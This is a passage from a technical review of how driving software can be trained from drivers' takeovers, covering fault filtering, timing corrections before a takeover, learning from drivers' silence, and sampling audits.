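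DRARL did best overall but was still too cautious in some tests. Its car got stuck in 18% of the tests with a person rushing across, and in the cut-in tests it got stuck almost as often as with a random start. The software trained by direct replay never got stuck, but it crashed in more than 40% of the tests.

Zhou and colleagues found that how much the software improved depended heavily on when the training scenes began. Starting at the disengagement itself hardly helped, because the mistake usually came earlier. Starting as early as possible was not best either.

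These results are evidence for choosing the right moment, but they don't test whether filtering out casual takeovers helps, because every training case involved another road user who behaved abnormally. Measuring the filter's benefit would require training one model on all takeovers and another on only those the filter keeps, then comparing the two.

### Learning from drivers' explanations

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Schwager had data on real interventions with the drivers' own reasons for them, collected in a road study. Schwager used these data to develop a program that sorts interventions using the car's recorded signals, so that Porsche could label data from customers' cars without questioning the customers. Schwager and colleagues report that neural networks successfully separated mandatory from voluntary interventions in this dataset, but their paper on the self-adjusting speed control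 gives no error rates.

The labels are better than frames of normal driving, but they come from 17 drivers of one speed-control system. A program that learned from them might not work for software that also steers. Even if the program separated mandatory from voluntary interventions perfectly, both groups would still contain software faults. For example, a driver may press the accelerator because the car has braked for a vehicle in another lane.

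Whether a driver repeatedly intervenes at the same place can also help show why they intervened. Schwager looked at 1,185 driver-place pairs, each with at least three usable passes. In 29% of the pairs, the driver intervened on at least two thirds of the passes. In 59%, the driver intervened on at most a quarter of the passes, and only 12% fell in between. Of the 1,500 preference-based interventions at these places, 84% happened where the driver intervened consistently.

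This suggests that drivers are fairly predictable at a particular place, but three passes are not many. A driver who intervened at random half the time would have a 50% chance of counting as consistent by intervening on at least two of the three. Schwager chose lenient limits because he had so little data, and recommends stricter ones for a large fleet.

Even a consistent intervention could reflect either the driver's taste or a fault in the software. Schwager had little data for comparing different drivers at the same place, because only 31 of the 1,666 places had data from at least five drivers. At one roundabout, five drivers intervened in the same way on 94% of passes. This looks like a problem with the car's behaviour there, but Schwager considers five people too few to justify a change for everyone.

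### How many of the remaining takeovers are faults

A filter's error rates do not directly show how clean the resulting training data will be. That also depends on how common faults were to begin with. If $\pi$ is the share of takeovers that reflect planning faults, $r$ the share of these that the filter keeps, and $k$ the share of other takeovers that it keeps by mistake, then the share of faults among the takeovers it keeps (its *precision*) is

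$$P = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)k}$$

If 30% of takeovers reflect planning faults, and the filter keeps 80% of those and 7.5% of the rest, then out of 1,000 takeovers it keeps 240 of the 300 faults and about 53 of the 700 others. Faults then make up 82% of the takeovers it keeps, compared with 30% without the filter. The 7.5% is DRARL's error rate on frames of normal driving, while the 30% and 80% are assumptions.

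The result gets worse quickly if faults are rarer or if real casual takeovers are harder to recognise. The table keeps the 80% fixed and changes the other two numbers:

| Share of all takeovers that are planning faults | Precision if the filter keeps 7.5% of the rest | Precision if it keeps 30% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 53% |
| 10% | 54% | 23% |
| 5% | 36% | 12% |

If the software improves while drivers keep taking over to park or to go faster, faults will cause a smaller share of takeovers. A filter that was good enough for an early version may then let through mostly false alarms, even though its error rates have not changed.

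The filter in the example also discards 60 faults, which are unlikely to be a random sample. DRARL would tend to lose those that happen in ordinary traffic or on an empty road. A model trained only on the cases the filter keeps would have many examples of rushing cyclists but few of needless waits at stop signs.

Reviewers can check for both kinds of error by sampling takeovers at random. In the example, about 230 of the takeovers the filter kept would be enough to estimate its precision to within about five percentage points, provided the reviewers judge them correctly. They also need to sample the discarded takeovers, 230 of which should include around 20 faults. If most of those faults involve a car waiting at an empty junction, the developer knows what kind of fault the filter misses.

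## Finding the moment at which the software went wrong

A developer who knows that a takeover reflects a real fault still has to find out when the fault began. The log marks when the driver took control but not when the software started driving badly, which may have been one second earlier or twenty. The model has to learn what to do at that earlier moment.

### Why the takeover comes late

Before taking over, a driver has to notice that something is wrong, decide to step in, and move a hand or foot. Published reaction times often leave out the time spent noticing the problem. California's rule for test vehicles measures reaction time from the moment the car alerts the test driver to a failure. On this measure, *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* (2016) gives averages of 0.83 seconds for Google's drivers and 0.84 for Mercedes-Benz's. A review, *Towards Safe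 and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), cites averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across four manufacturers. When the software simply drives badly, nothing alerts the driver, so the full delay is probably longer.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, used a driving simulator to study failures that came without an alert. Partway round a bend, the automation began to steer slightly wrong, and the driver had to pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over. According to Mole and colleagues, people in earlier laboratory studies reacted to critical and obvious steering failures within about 1–2 seconds. In the simulator study, drivers took longer to react, and their reaction times varied more, when the car drifted more slowly. In about one trial in seven, the driver had not taken over when the trial ended at 15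 seconds. In 2.5% of trials, the driver took over before anything had gone wrong. A developer therefore can't find when the error began by subtracting a standard reaction time from the time of the takeover.

Acting takes time too, especially if the driver's hands are off the wheel. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study with 32 people, found steering reaction times of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, including the time to get the hands back on the wheel. When the system reached its limits in a bend, none of the 32 stayed in their lane. In another test the car braked for no reason, and 25 of them failed to override it with the accelerator, so logs of their drives would contain the fault but no effective correction.

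Drivers also wait on purpose. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervising simulated cars watched a slow mistake develop to see whether the software would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues expect people to wait longer as the software gets better, because they will trust it more. If so, a correction that fits the current delays will be too small once the software improves.

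The most dangerous moment in the log is also a poor indicator of when the software went wrong, since in Wang and Zhou's recordings the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

Some software errors happen much longer before the driver intervenes than human delay can explain. Suppose a car at 50 km/h chooses the wrong lane 20 seconds before its turn. The lane may be safe, and the driver may see nothing wrong until the junction, almost 280 metres later. Even a driver who then reacts instantly takes control 20 seconds after the error.

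### What the model learns from a late correction

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a parked van 33 metres ahead, with no room to pass, and the software does not slow the car. After two seconds the driver brakes at 4 m/s² and stops half a metre from the van.

Imitation learning needs a target path for every plan the model makes, including the one it made two seconds before the takeover. If the developer uses the recorded path, the target for that plan is to hold 10 metres per second for 20 metres and then brake hard. The model learns not to brake until the van is 13 metres away. If it brakes a tenth of a second later than the driver, it travels another metre and hits the van. By braking two seconds earlier, the car could have stopped in the same place with a deceleration of about 1.5 m/s².

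The developer could instead discard everything before the takeover and train only on the driver's braking. The model would then learn to brake for a van 13 metres away, but not to avoid getting that close at speed. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path until someone takes the controls just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees, but may keep veering off the path.

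They also measured how delays in correction affect performance, using a simulated walking figure because a program could play the expert there and control the delay precisely. With equally large sets of corrections, the figure's average reward was 4,165 after training on prompt corrections, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

### The pre-takeover window

The simplest way to allow for the delay between the software's mistake and the driver's takeover is to assume that the software drove badly throughout a fixed period before each takeover, called the *pre-takeover window*. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with robots that handle objects. It marks a fixed number of steps before each human correction as undesirable and trains the robot to avoid the actions taken in them.

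No single window length suits every takeover, because a short window can miss the cause and a long one can mark good plans as bad. Suppose the car should have begun braking for the van 1.5 seconds before the driver did, and that the model makes ten plans a second. A six-second window marks 60 plans as bad, 45 of which were fine. If the car instead chose the wrong lane 20 seconds before the takeover, the same window misses the first 14 seconds of the error, including the lane choice itself. A one-second window would avoid marking the 45 good plans before the van, but it would miss 5 of the 15 bad ones and the first 19 seconds of the lane error.

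Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested an earlier method that learns to avoid the situations just before a takeover. Marking all 30 steps before each takeover as bad worked poorly, apparently because many of those steps were harmless. Marking all other steps as good can also fail, because people let some mistakes pass. Even after Zhu and colleagues adjusted the method, all of its test runs on a simulated motorway ended with the car crashing or leaving its side of the road.

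In their own method, the supervisor rates how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The method then compares 30-step stretches of driving. A stretch that made a tolerant supervisor step in must have been worse than one that an equally tolerant or stricter supervisor let pass. A network learns from many such comparisons how bad each step was, so the steps in a window no longer all count as equally bad. On the motorway, 34% of runs ended early, compared with 85% after training on the corrections alone. With rougher lateness labels, the figure was 58%. The benefit was much smaller at a simulated junction (40% against 45%), where the cars completed the turn about equally often with either method.

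These were simple two-dimensional simulations, with supervisors who answered a question about every takeover. Tesla's experience with its menu suggests that customers would answer carelessly. They might also not know the answer, because a driver who only notices the van at the last moment can't say how long the software had been failing to respond to it.

A short fixed window before each takeover can work if the delay between the software's mistake and the takeover hardly varies. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-second window. Its driving model writes a sentence about what it is going to do before it plans a path, so the researchers could attach a warning to the frames in that window (for example, to stop now to avoid a collision) without knowing the correct path. Adding these frames to the training data raised the average time to collision in simulation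 from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. But in this study a program took over according to fixed rules, for example when it would have slowed down and the model had failed to respond for half a second. The delay varies far more when a human driver takes over.

### Moving the correction back in time

*Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) was an early paper to include the supervisor's unknown reaction delay in its problem statement. It shows a simulated car that is already out of its lane three images before the human steers it back. The researchers tried to fill in what the car should have done in those images instead of marking them as bad.

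Their first technique, backtracking, replaces the recorded controls over the last $M$ frames before the correction with a blend from what the model was doing $M$ frames earlier to what the human did. Suppose $M$ is 4, which is one second in their data, and steering runs from −1 to 1. If the model was steering at 0 and the human then steered at 0.4, an even blend gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the frames in between. The model learns to start turning gently before the human did. Schwager's speed control for InnoDrive similarly extends a press of the accelerator backwards along the road.

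The second technique splits the model into two parts. One predicts a goal, a compressed description of what the cameras should show a little later, and the other computes the steering and braking needed to get there. A late correction and a prompt one look different while they happen, but if both bring the car back to the same path, they lead to the same goal. The goal must therefore be far enough ahead for the human to have finished correcting, but not so far that the second part can't compute how to reach it. Bi and colleagues tried five intervals, from 0.25 to 3.75 seconds ahead, and 1.25 seconds worked best.

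In the CARLA driving simulator, the model that combined both techniques drove longest before it needed another correction. Bi and colleagues also tried backtracking on a miniature truck, about a third of a metre long, that drove among pedestrians. They describe their approach as a heuristic. Its weakness is that it again relies on a fixed period, since backtracking assumes that the model was still driving correctly $M$ frames before the correction. Backtracking also treats every correction as justified, so a needless correction would teach the model to make the same needless movement sooner.

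### Choosing between earlier corrections and the model's own plans

Ren and colleagues also move the driver's correction earlier in time, but they try several shifts and use a trained program, the *scorer*, to select one. The scorer can also select one of the model's own plans or leave the recorded path unchanged. Their 11,162 takeover segments contain about 4 million usable frames. In the raw logs, 35.8% of the takeovers involved navigation, 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% avoiding obstacles.

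For a plan made at time $t$, they build each earlier correction as

$$\tau_{t,j} = \{\,p_t(k\delta + \Delta_j) - p_t(\Delta_j)\,\}_{k=1}^{60}, \qquad \Delta_j = 0.5j \text{ seconds}$$

Here $p_t(s)$ is the car's actual position $s$ seconds after $t$, measured from its position at $t$, and $\delta$ is 0.1 seconds. The formula takes the path that the car drove from $\Delta_j$ seconds after $t$ onwards and slides it back so that it starts where the car is at $t$. With $j$ from 1 to 5, the correction starts between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier than it did on the road.

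For the car approaching the van at 10 metres per second, the plan made two seconds before the takeover changes like this when the correction moves one second earlier:

| Time from now | Distance on the recorded path | Distance with the correction 1 s earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 m | 10 m |
| 2 s | 20 m | 18 m |
| 3 s | 28 m | 22 m |
| 4 s | 32 m | 22.5 m |
| 5 s | 32.5 m | 22.5 m |

The car now stops 10.5 metres from the van instead of half a metre. It still brakes at 4 m/s², because the shift changes when the driver's correction begins but not how strong it is. A gentler stop would have to come from one of the model's own plans.

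Shifting works less well for steering. At 10 metres per second, a car that turns two seconds early turns 20 metres before the junction. In two of the four scenes Ren and colleagues illustrate, some of the shifted paths leave the drivable area. They discard a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its direction by more than 30°, but this misses some bad paths. They therefore add the 32 paths the deployed model had planned and three randomly stretched or shrunk copies of each. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, this makes 134 candidates.

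The scorer is a network that looks at the scene and gives each candidate a number. Most of what it knows comes from copying. In every frame, training rewards it for ranking highest the candidate closest to the path that the car really took. That is sensible during normal driving and after a takeover, but in the six seconds before a takeover the recorded path may contain the error. Ren and colleagues reduce the weight of copying there to a tenth and add a second term, the *unpaired preference loss*:

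$$L_{\text{UP}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,s(\tau^*) - \tilde{s}}\big)\big], \qquad \tilde{s} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s(\tau_i)}\Big)$$

$s(\tau^*)$ is the score of the recorded path, and $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average of the $n$ alternatives' scores that gives more weight to high scores. $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over all frames in the six-second windows. The loss is 1.31 if $s(\tau^*)$ is one point above $\tilde{s}$, 0.31 if it is one point below, and 0.05 if it is three points below. Training therefore lowers the recorded path's score relative to those of the alternatives.

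It is "unpaired" because it doesn't label any particular alternative as better than what the car did. Nobody drove the alternatives, so the log doesn't record how they would have turned out. The scorer has to choose among them using what it has learned from frames in which the driving was probably good.

The scorer then decides which training targets to change:

$$\bar{\tau}_t = \begin{cases} \tau_t^{\text{best}} & \text{if } 0 < t_o - t \le 6 \text{ s and } s^{\text{best}} - s^{\text{rec}} > 0.1 \\ \tau_t^{*} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

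Here $t_o$ is the time of the takeover, $s^{\text{best}}$ is the highest score among the candidates, and $s^{\text{rec}}$ is the score of the recorded path. A target changes only if it is within six seconds before a takeover and some candidate is clearly better. In a sample of training data, 34% of the targets in the window changed. The window is still fixed, but it now only limits which targets the scorer can change. If the car drove well for the first four of the six seconds, a good scorer will leave most of the targets from those four seconds unchanged.

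Finally, Ren and colleagues use the new targets to retrain the part of the driving model that plans and selects paths. The scorer does not run in the car.

### Results in rebuilt scenes

Ren and colleagues tested the models in 596 rebuilt scenes. As the simulated car moves, the simulator generates new camera images and laser scans from its position. Hardware problems spoiled some runs, which left 587 scenes for the main comparison. The table shows the share that each model passed, with scene counts worked out from the percentages:

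| Kind of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Replaced targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic (bypass) | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
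| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

The deployed model failed 171 scenes, the model trained by direct imitation failed 145, and the model trained on replaced targets failed 108. In one scene, a pedestrian enters the car's path. The deployed model brakes at about 2.5 m/s² and hits the pedestrian, while the retrained model brakes sooner and harder, at about 3.8 m/s², and stops in time.

Direct imitation made the software perform slightly worse in cut-in and bypass scenes. That would be expected if copying teaches late reactions, because a car that cuts in leaves little time to respond. But the difference was only five more failures among 245 cut-ins and one more among 49 bypasses, which could be chance. Some methods that changed the recorded targets also did worse on cut-ins. One of them adjusted each recorded path using fixed penalties for things like collisions, and its pass rate on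 cut-ins fell to 81.63%.

That method passed 71.89% of all scenes, barely more than the deployed model. Choosing among the candidates with fixed rules instead of the scorer gave 75.13%, about the same as direct imitation. The closest competitor, at 77.34%, used the same kind of scorer but trained the planner directly to produce paths with high scores. Ren and colleagues suspect that the planner began producing paths unlike those the scorer was trained on, which made the scores unreliable.

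### Which parts of the method matter

Ren and colleagues also tested versions of their method with parts removed or changed. Because different runs failed for hardware reasons, these comparisons use 594 or 591 scenes, on which the full method scores 81.48% or 81.39%.

| Change | Scenes passed | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Only one earlier correction (0.5 s) | 75.25% | 81.48% |
| Three earlier corrections (up to 1.5 s) | 75.93% | 81.48% |
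| No random copies of the model's plans | 73.23% | 81.48% |
| Five random copies of each plan instead of three | 78.62% | 81.48% |
| Scorer trained without the preference loss | 77.16% | 81.39% |
| Scorer trained on pairs, with the recorded path as the better one | 76.31% | 81.39% |
| Targets replaced without the six-second limit or the 0.1 margin | 79.36% | 81.39% |

Almost all the benefit of extra shifts came from adding the two longest, 2.0 and 2.5 seconds. Many drivers may have corrected the car at least two seconds too late, which is plausible if they first waited to see what the software would do. But the benefit could also have come from giving the scorer more candidates to choose from. Ren and colleagues did not test the long shifts alone, or any shift beyond 2.5 seconds. They give one result per setting, so differences of a point or two may mean little.

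Earlier corrections alone were not enough. Without the random copies, the method did slightly worse than direct imitation had done in the main comparison. Replacing too much of the record also hurt. In the last row, without the two limits, the scorer replaced 78% of the targets before takeovers instead of 34%, and the model passed fewer scenes. Likewise, in DRARL's training results, starting the training scenes as early as possible was not best.

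### What the tests leave open

The other vehicles in these scenes replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, which can make a model look worse or better than it is. This matters more than usual for a method that makes the car react sooner, so the true improvement could be smaller or larger than the 10.7 points measured in simulation.

A model only has to get through automated checks to pass a scene, mainly for valid output and for collisions with moving objects, obstacles and kerbs. Ren and colleagues did not measure whether people take over less often on the road with the new model. Earlier braking might even annoy some drivers into pressing the accelerator.

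A separate test of the scorer used 15,202 frames of expert driving without takeovers. Over six seconds, the path the scorer chose was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's, compared with 1.75 metres for a scorer trained without the preference loss. The best available candidate was 0.33 metres away. This shows that the scorer can identify good driving to some extent, but not whether it replaces targets at the moments when the software was wrong. To check that, people could watch a sample of takeovers, mark when each error began, and compare their marks with the scorer's replacements.

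The method also only partly corrects for unnecessary takeovers. If a driver takes over to stop for coffee, the scorer may replace the training targets from before the takeover with the model's plan to drive on. But the targets after the takeover are always the recorded path, so the model is still trained to pull in at the café.

The six-second window misses errors that begin long before the takeover. Navigation was the most common reason for takeovers in the raw logs, but none of the checks that Ren and colleagues name tests whether the car takes the right road. If the car chose the wrong lane 20 seconds before its turn, the recording will normally include that choice, but the window won't, so the developer trains the model to repeat it.

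## What can be inferred when the driver does nothing

In the wrong-lane example, the driver did nothing for most of the 20 seconds before taking over, and a developer could easily mistake that silence for approval. Silence, meaning that the software is on and the driver makes no input, makes up nearly all supervised driving. Even Schwager's drivers, who intervened about every 100 seconds, would let roughly a thousand plans pass between interventions if the software made ten plans a second.

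When a driver does not intervene, it is safer to conclude that the software drove well enough for that driver to tolerate than that it drove well. If the car hesitates at an empty junction, for example, one driver may press the accelerator after a second and another after three, while a third just waits. The software makes the same mistake each time, but the third recording shows no intervention. Even the safer conclusion assumes that the driver was watching and could see what was wrong.

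### Expert Intervention Learning

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a training method that treats a supervisor's inaction as a sign that the car is driving well enough. The method assumes that the supervisor finds some actions acceptable in each situation and does nothing while the car keeps to them, even if the supervisor would have driven differently. It also assumes that as soon as the car does something unacceptable, the supervisor takes over and brings it back. A longer version of the paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), added a test with an inconsistent supervisor.

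The car learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that gives a cost to each action $a$ in each situation $s$, and it always picks the action with the lowest cost. With $B$ as the highest acceptable cost, each part of the recording puts a constraint on $Q$:

| Part of the recording | Assumption | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Silent driving, except just before a takeover | Good enough | $Q(s,a) \le B$ |
| The last steps before a takeover | Bad | $Q(s,a) > B$ |
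| The supervisor's own driving | Better than any other action $a'$ | $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ |

The second row is the period before a takeover. If the supervisor needs some time to recover, the developer can also mark the start of the recovery as bad, because the car should learn to avoid getting into that position.

Training penalises violations of these constraints. A silent step adds $\max(0,\,Q-B)$ to the loss, and a bad step adds $\max(0,\,B-Q)$. A step driven by the supervisor adds a similar penalty for every alternative with a lower cost than the supervisor's action. Spencer and colleagues set $B$ to 0. A silent step with a cost of 0.3 then adds 0.3 to the loss, so training lowers its cost. A silent step with a cost of −2 adds nothing, because the method is not designed to improve driving that the supervisor already tolerates.

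Without the first two rows, the car would learn how to recover but not how to avoid situations that require it. Spencer and colleagues give a small example in which a car copies every correction perfectly but still needs correcting on every run.

They tested the method on a car a tenth of normal size, which chose among 64 short manoeuvres. A person supervised it and tried to intervene consistently. The table shows how many steps of driving each method needed before the car reliably took a right turn without a collision, and how it drove at the end of training:

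| Method | Steps driven by the supervisor | All steps | Steering jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating full demonstrations | Over 1,680, without success | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Corrections only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

EIL, which also learns from the steps where the supervisor does nothing, took twice as many steps to teach this car to avoid collisions as training on corrections alone, but it made the steering much smoother. Corrections are largely sharp recoveries, and the steps without intervention balanced them with examples of ordinary driving. In simulation, where a program acted as the supervisor, EIL learned fastest by either count of steps.

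The simulation results also depended heavily on the supervisor. A very strict one took over so often that the car seldom got into new situations, while a very tolerant one gave it almost nothing to learn from. In a simulated racing game, the supervising program often rated similar-looking scenes very differently, so some bad situations were counted as good. EIL learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. Schwager and colleagues decided against this family of methods for Porsche's speed control because they could not expect ordinary drivers to intervene consistently.

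Spencer and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the car can learn to stay within the acceptable region almost as well as its design permits, even if the supervisor has only an emergency stop button. But the supervisor's behaviour defines that region, so if the supervisor is asleep, any way of driving counts as acceptable.

### Predicting when a person will step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat silence less literally. Their method for training robots estimates how likely a person was to intervene at each step, so silence counts for more when an intervention was likely. A simplified version of their formula is

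$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q_{\text{human}} - Q_{\text{expected}} - c\big)$$

Here a higher $Q$ is better, unlike in EIL. $Q_{\text{human}}$ is the value of what the person would do, and $Q_{\text{expected}}$ is the average value of what the person thinks the robot is about to do. The effort of intervening is $c$, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. The full version also averages over the actions the person might choose.

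Suppose $c$ is 2. The chance that a driver intervenes is then 2% if they expect the car to do as well as they would, 16% if they expect its action to be one point worse than their own, and 98% if they expect it to be four points worse. Compared with a driver who foresees no error, one who foresees a serious (four-point) error is about 43 times less likely to do nothing, but one who foresees a mild (one-point) error is only 14% less likely to. A developer can therefore learn something about serious, visible errors when drivers do nothing, but very little about mild ones.

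Korkmaz and Bıyık jointly train the robot's policy, which chooses its actions, and a second network that estimates what the person expects the robot to do. At every step, training compares the predicted chance of an intervention with what the person did. If the prediction was 60% and the person did nothing, the penalty is $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$, compared with 0.11 for a prediction of 10%. Training can lower the penalty by moving the policy closer to what the person seems to have expected, which usually means continuing much as before. When the person intervenes, a second loss term trains the policy to reproduce the person's action.

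In four simulated tasks, MILE did as well as or better than the other methods after one round of training. But these tests favour MILE because the simulated people intervened according to its own formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık then had a real person supervise a robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. With MILE, the arm succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other methods barely improved. In a study with ten people on the same task, MILE predicted interventions better than either a neural network trained on the earlier rounds or always predicting that nobody would intervene.

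The ten people intervened about 30–40% of the time, so inaction was much rarer than it is in a car, and probably more informative. Korkmaz and Bıyık also had to set $c$ separately for each task. A carmaker would have to estimate $c$ for drivers who differ and whose effort changes whenever the carmaker adds or removes a menu.

MILE treats each moment separately, but people may decide whether to intervene based on several moments. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm for about 200,000 steps. The ratio of the value of the robot's action to that of the best available action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. People tended to intervene when the robot had stopped making progress over several steps. A lack of intervention at one moment is therefore weak evidence about the robot's action at that moment. This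 doesn't directly refute MILE, whose formula depends on what the person expects rather than on what the robot does.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore proposed a model in which the chance of an intervention depends on recent progress. The model ranked six training methods in the same order as tests with real people did, although six is a small number. If drivers behave similarly, the driver at the stop sign will press the accelerator only after the car has made no progress for a while, so not pressing it during the first second or two would not mean they approved of the wait.

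### Whether the driver is watching

The participants in these robot studies were asked to supervise. Drivers of Level 2 cars must also supervise, but many do other things as well. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a literature review that attributes this to the passive role, monotony and boredom. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people looked at a tablet less often when driving by hand than with the automation on.

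The best numbers come from two field studies, each a month long, by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that 29 people with a Volvo S90 were more likely to eat, groom themselves or use electronics when its Pilot Assist was steering than when they drove unassisted. The researchers divided the drivers into three groups because the software changed during the study. The group with the newest version was distracted for more than 30% of the time they used it. The other two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month.

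The second study followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. In about 12,000 miles with the system on, they triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every three miles. About half of these came while the driver had a hand on the wheel, so the warnings are a poor measure of inattention. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, but the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%. Escalations fell because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, not because they had become more attentive. They looked away from the road more often around the warnings than before.

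Both studies used older cars, and at the time Autopilot checked attention only through a steering wheel sensor. Newer cars may be better at keeping drivers' eyes on the road, but drivers also have more reason to trust the software as it improves. An earlier IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers of one car model became more likely to look at or pick up a phone as they got used to adaptive cruise control.

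When a driver trusts the software, their inaction can be uninformative even if they are watching the road. In MILE's formula, the driver reacts to what they expect the car to do. If they wrongly believe that the software has detected a cyclist, they expect the car to slow down, and the chance that they intervene stays at 2% until the car visibly fails to slow down. Korkmaz and Bıyık name such inaccurate expectations as a limitation of their method.

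A developer with a driver-facing camera, such as the one in openpilot devices, could interpret a driver's inaction based on where the driver was looking. If a driver watched the road throughout a turn and didn't intervene, that is at least some evidence that the turn was tolerable, whereas inaction from a driver who was looking at a phone is almost no evidence about the software.

### Faults that attentive drivers let pass

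The driver cannot see some faults. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the car may drive just as it would have if it had detected them, but next time the pedestrian may step into the road. The recording may not reveal such a fault either. Wang and Zhou's data, for example, don't include which vehicle the factory system had chosen to follow.

Drivers also let faults pass because they are curious whether the car will correct itself, as the Tesla owner on the forum was. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of waiting, and there seem to be no figures on how often it happens on the road. Drivers may also tolerate mild steering faults, such as the clumsy right turn, to avoid switching the software off.

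When a driver does nothing, a fault detector's alarm may still be correct, which affects how developers judge these programs. Wang and Zhou's looming-based alarm, for example, also went off during some approaches in which the assistance stayed on. These are false alarms if the goal is to predict what drivers will do, but some could be real faults in which the car closed in too fast and the driver tolerated it or was looking elsewhere.

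### Treating silence as unlabelled

Suppose a developer has 10,000 short segments of driving, of which 200 contain a fault. Drivers intervene in 40% of the segments with a fault and in 1% of the others. The 40% is an assumption, but it would fit drivers who are distracted 30% of the time, miss every fault while distracted, and correct 57% of the faults that occur while they are paying attention.

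| | Driver intervenes | Driver does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No fault | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 178 | 9,822 | 10,000 |

When the driver does nothing, the chance that a segment contains a fault falls only from 2% to 1.2%. If the developer marks all these silent segments as good, 98.8% of the labels are correct, but marking every segment as good without looking at the driver would be correct 98% of the time.

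The wrong labels do more damage than you would expect from their number, because they include 60% of all the faults. Suppose the developer trains a program to recognise bad driving, and the faults look much alike. The training data contains 120 faults labelled as good driving and 80 labelled as bad, so the program would classify another such fault as good driving.

The alternative is to leave the silent segments without a label. Statisticians call this learning from *positive and unlabelled examples*. The positive examples here are the faults that drivers caught, and the unlabelled ones are a mixture of good driving and faults that drivers let pass. Reviewers first have to remove the 98 interventions that did not involve a fault. If drivers are equally likely to catch every fault, then for a segment $x$

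$$P(\text{caught fault} \mid x) = e \, P(\text{fault} \mid x)$$

where $e$ is the share of faults that drivers catch, 0.4 in the example. The developer can train a program to distinguish the caught faults from everything else, then divide its estimates by $e$. If the program gives a segment a 20% chance of being a caught fault, the chance that it contains a fault is 50%.

Drivers catch some kinds of fault more often than others. Suppose that 100 of the 200 faults are swerves, of which drivers catch 75, and the other 100 are missed detections, of which they catch 5. The total caught is still 80, so $e$ is still 0.4. For an obvious missed detection, a well-trained program would give a 5% chance of a caught fault, and dividing by 0.4 raises this only to 12.5%, although the segment certainly contains a fault. For an obvious swerve, the same calculation gives 188%, which is impossible. The developer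 therefore needs a separate $e$ for each kind of fault, and cannot estimate these values from the interventions alone.

### Auditing a random sample of silent driving

To find out what drivers let pass, the developer can have people review a random sample of silent segments. In the example, a sample of 500 would contain about six faults. That would show that silent faults exist but would not give an accurate count, because the total among all 9,822 segments could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 255. In a sample of 3,000, reviewers would find about 37 faults, which narrows the range to roughly 90 to 150.

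From the larger sample, the developer could estimate that drivers catch about 40% of faults and see which kinds they miss. If nearly all the faults without an intervention were missed detections, the developer would know that interventions are almost useless for finding missed detections. The sample would also provide a few thousand segments that someone had checked and found good, which is better evidence than the lack of an intervention.

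Reviewers would need to be very accurate. If they reported faults in 1% of the good segments, they would add about five false faults among the 500, almost as many as the six real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every reported fault. Reviewers also need to see what the software detected and planned, because video of the road alone won't show whether the software missed a pedestrian.

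Because reviewers have limited time, the developer may want them to check a larger share of the segments where faults are likely, such as those in which the driver was looking away. This works as long as the developer records each segment's probability of being picked and weights the results accordingly. If reviewers check one in ten segments with a distracted driver and one in a hundred of the others, each fault found in the first group counts as ten and each fault found in the second counts as a hundred.

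If a fleet records only when a driver intervenes or something unusual happens, the developer has no recordings of ordinary driving without interventions to audit. To get them, the developer has to add a trigger that saves some driving at random.

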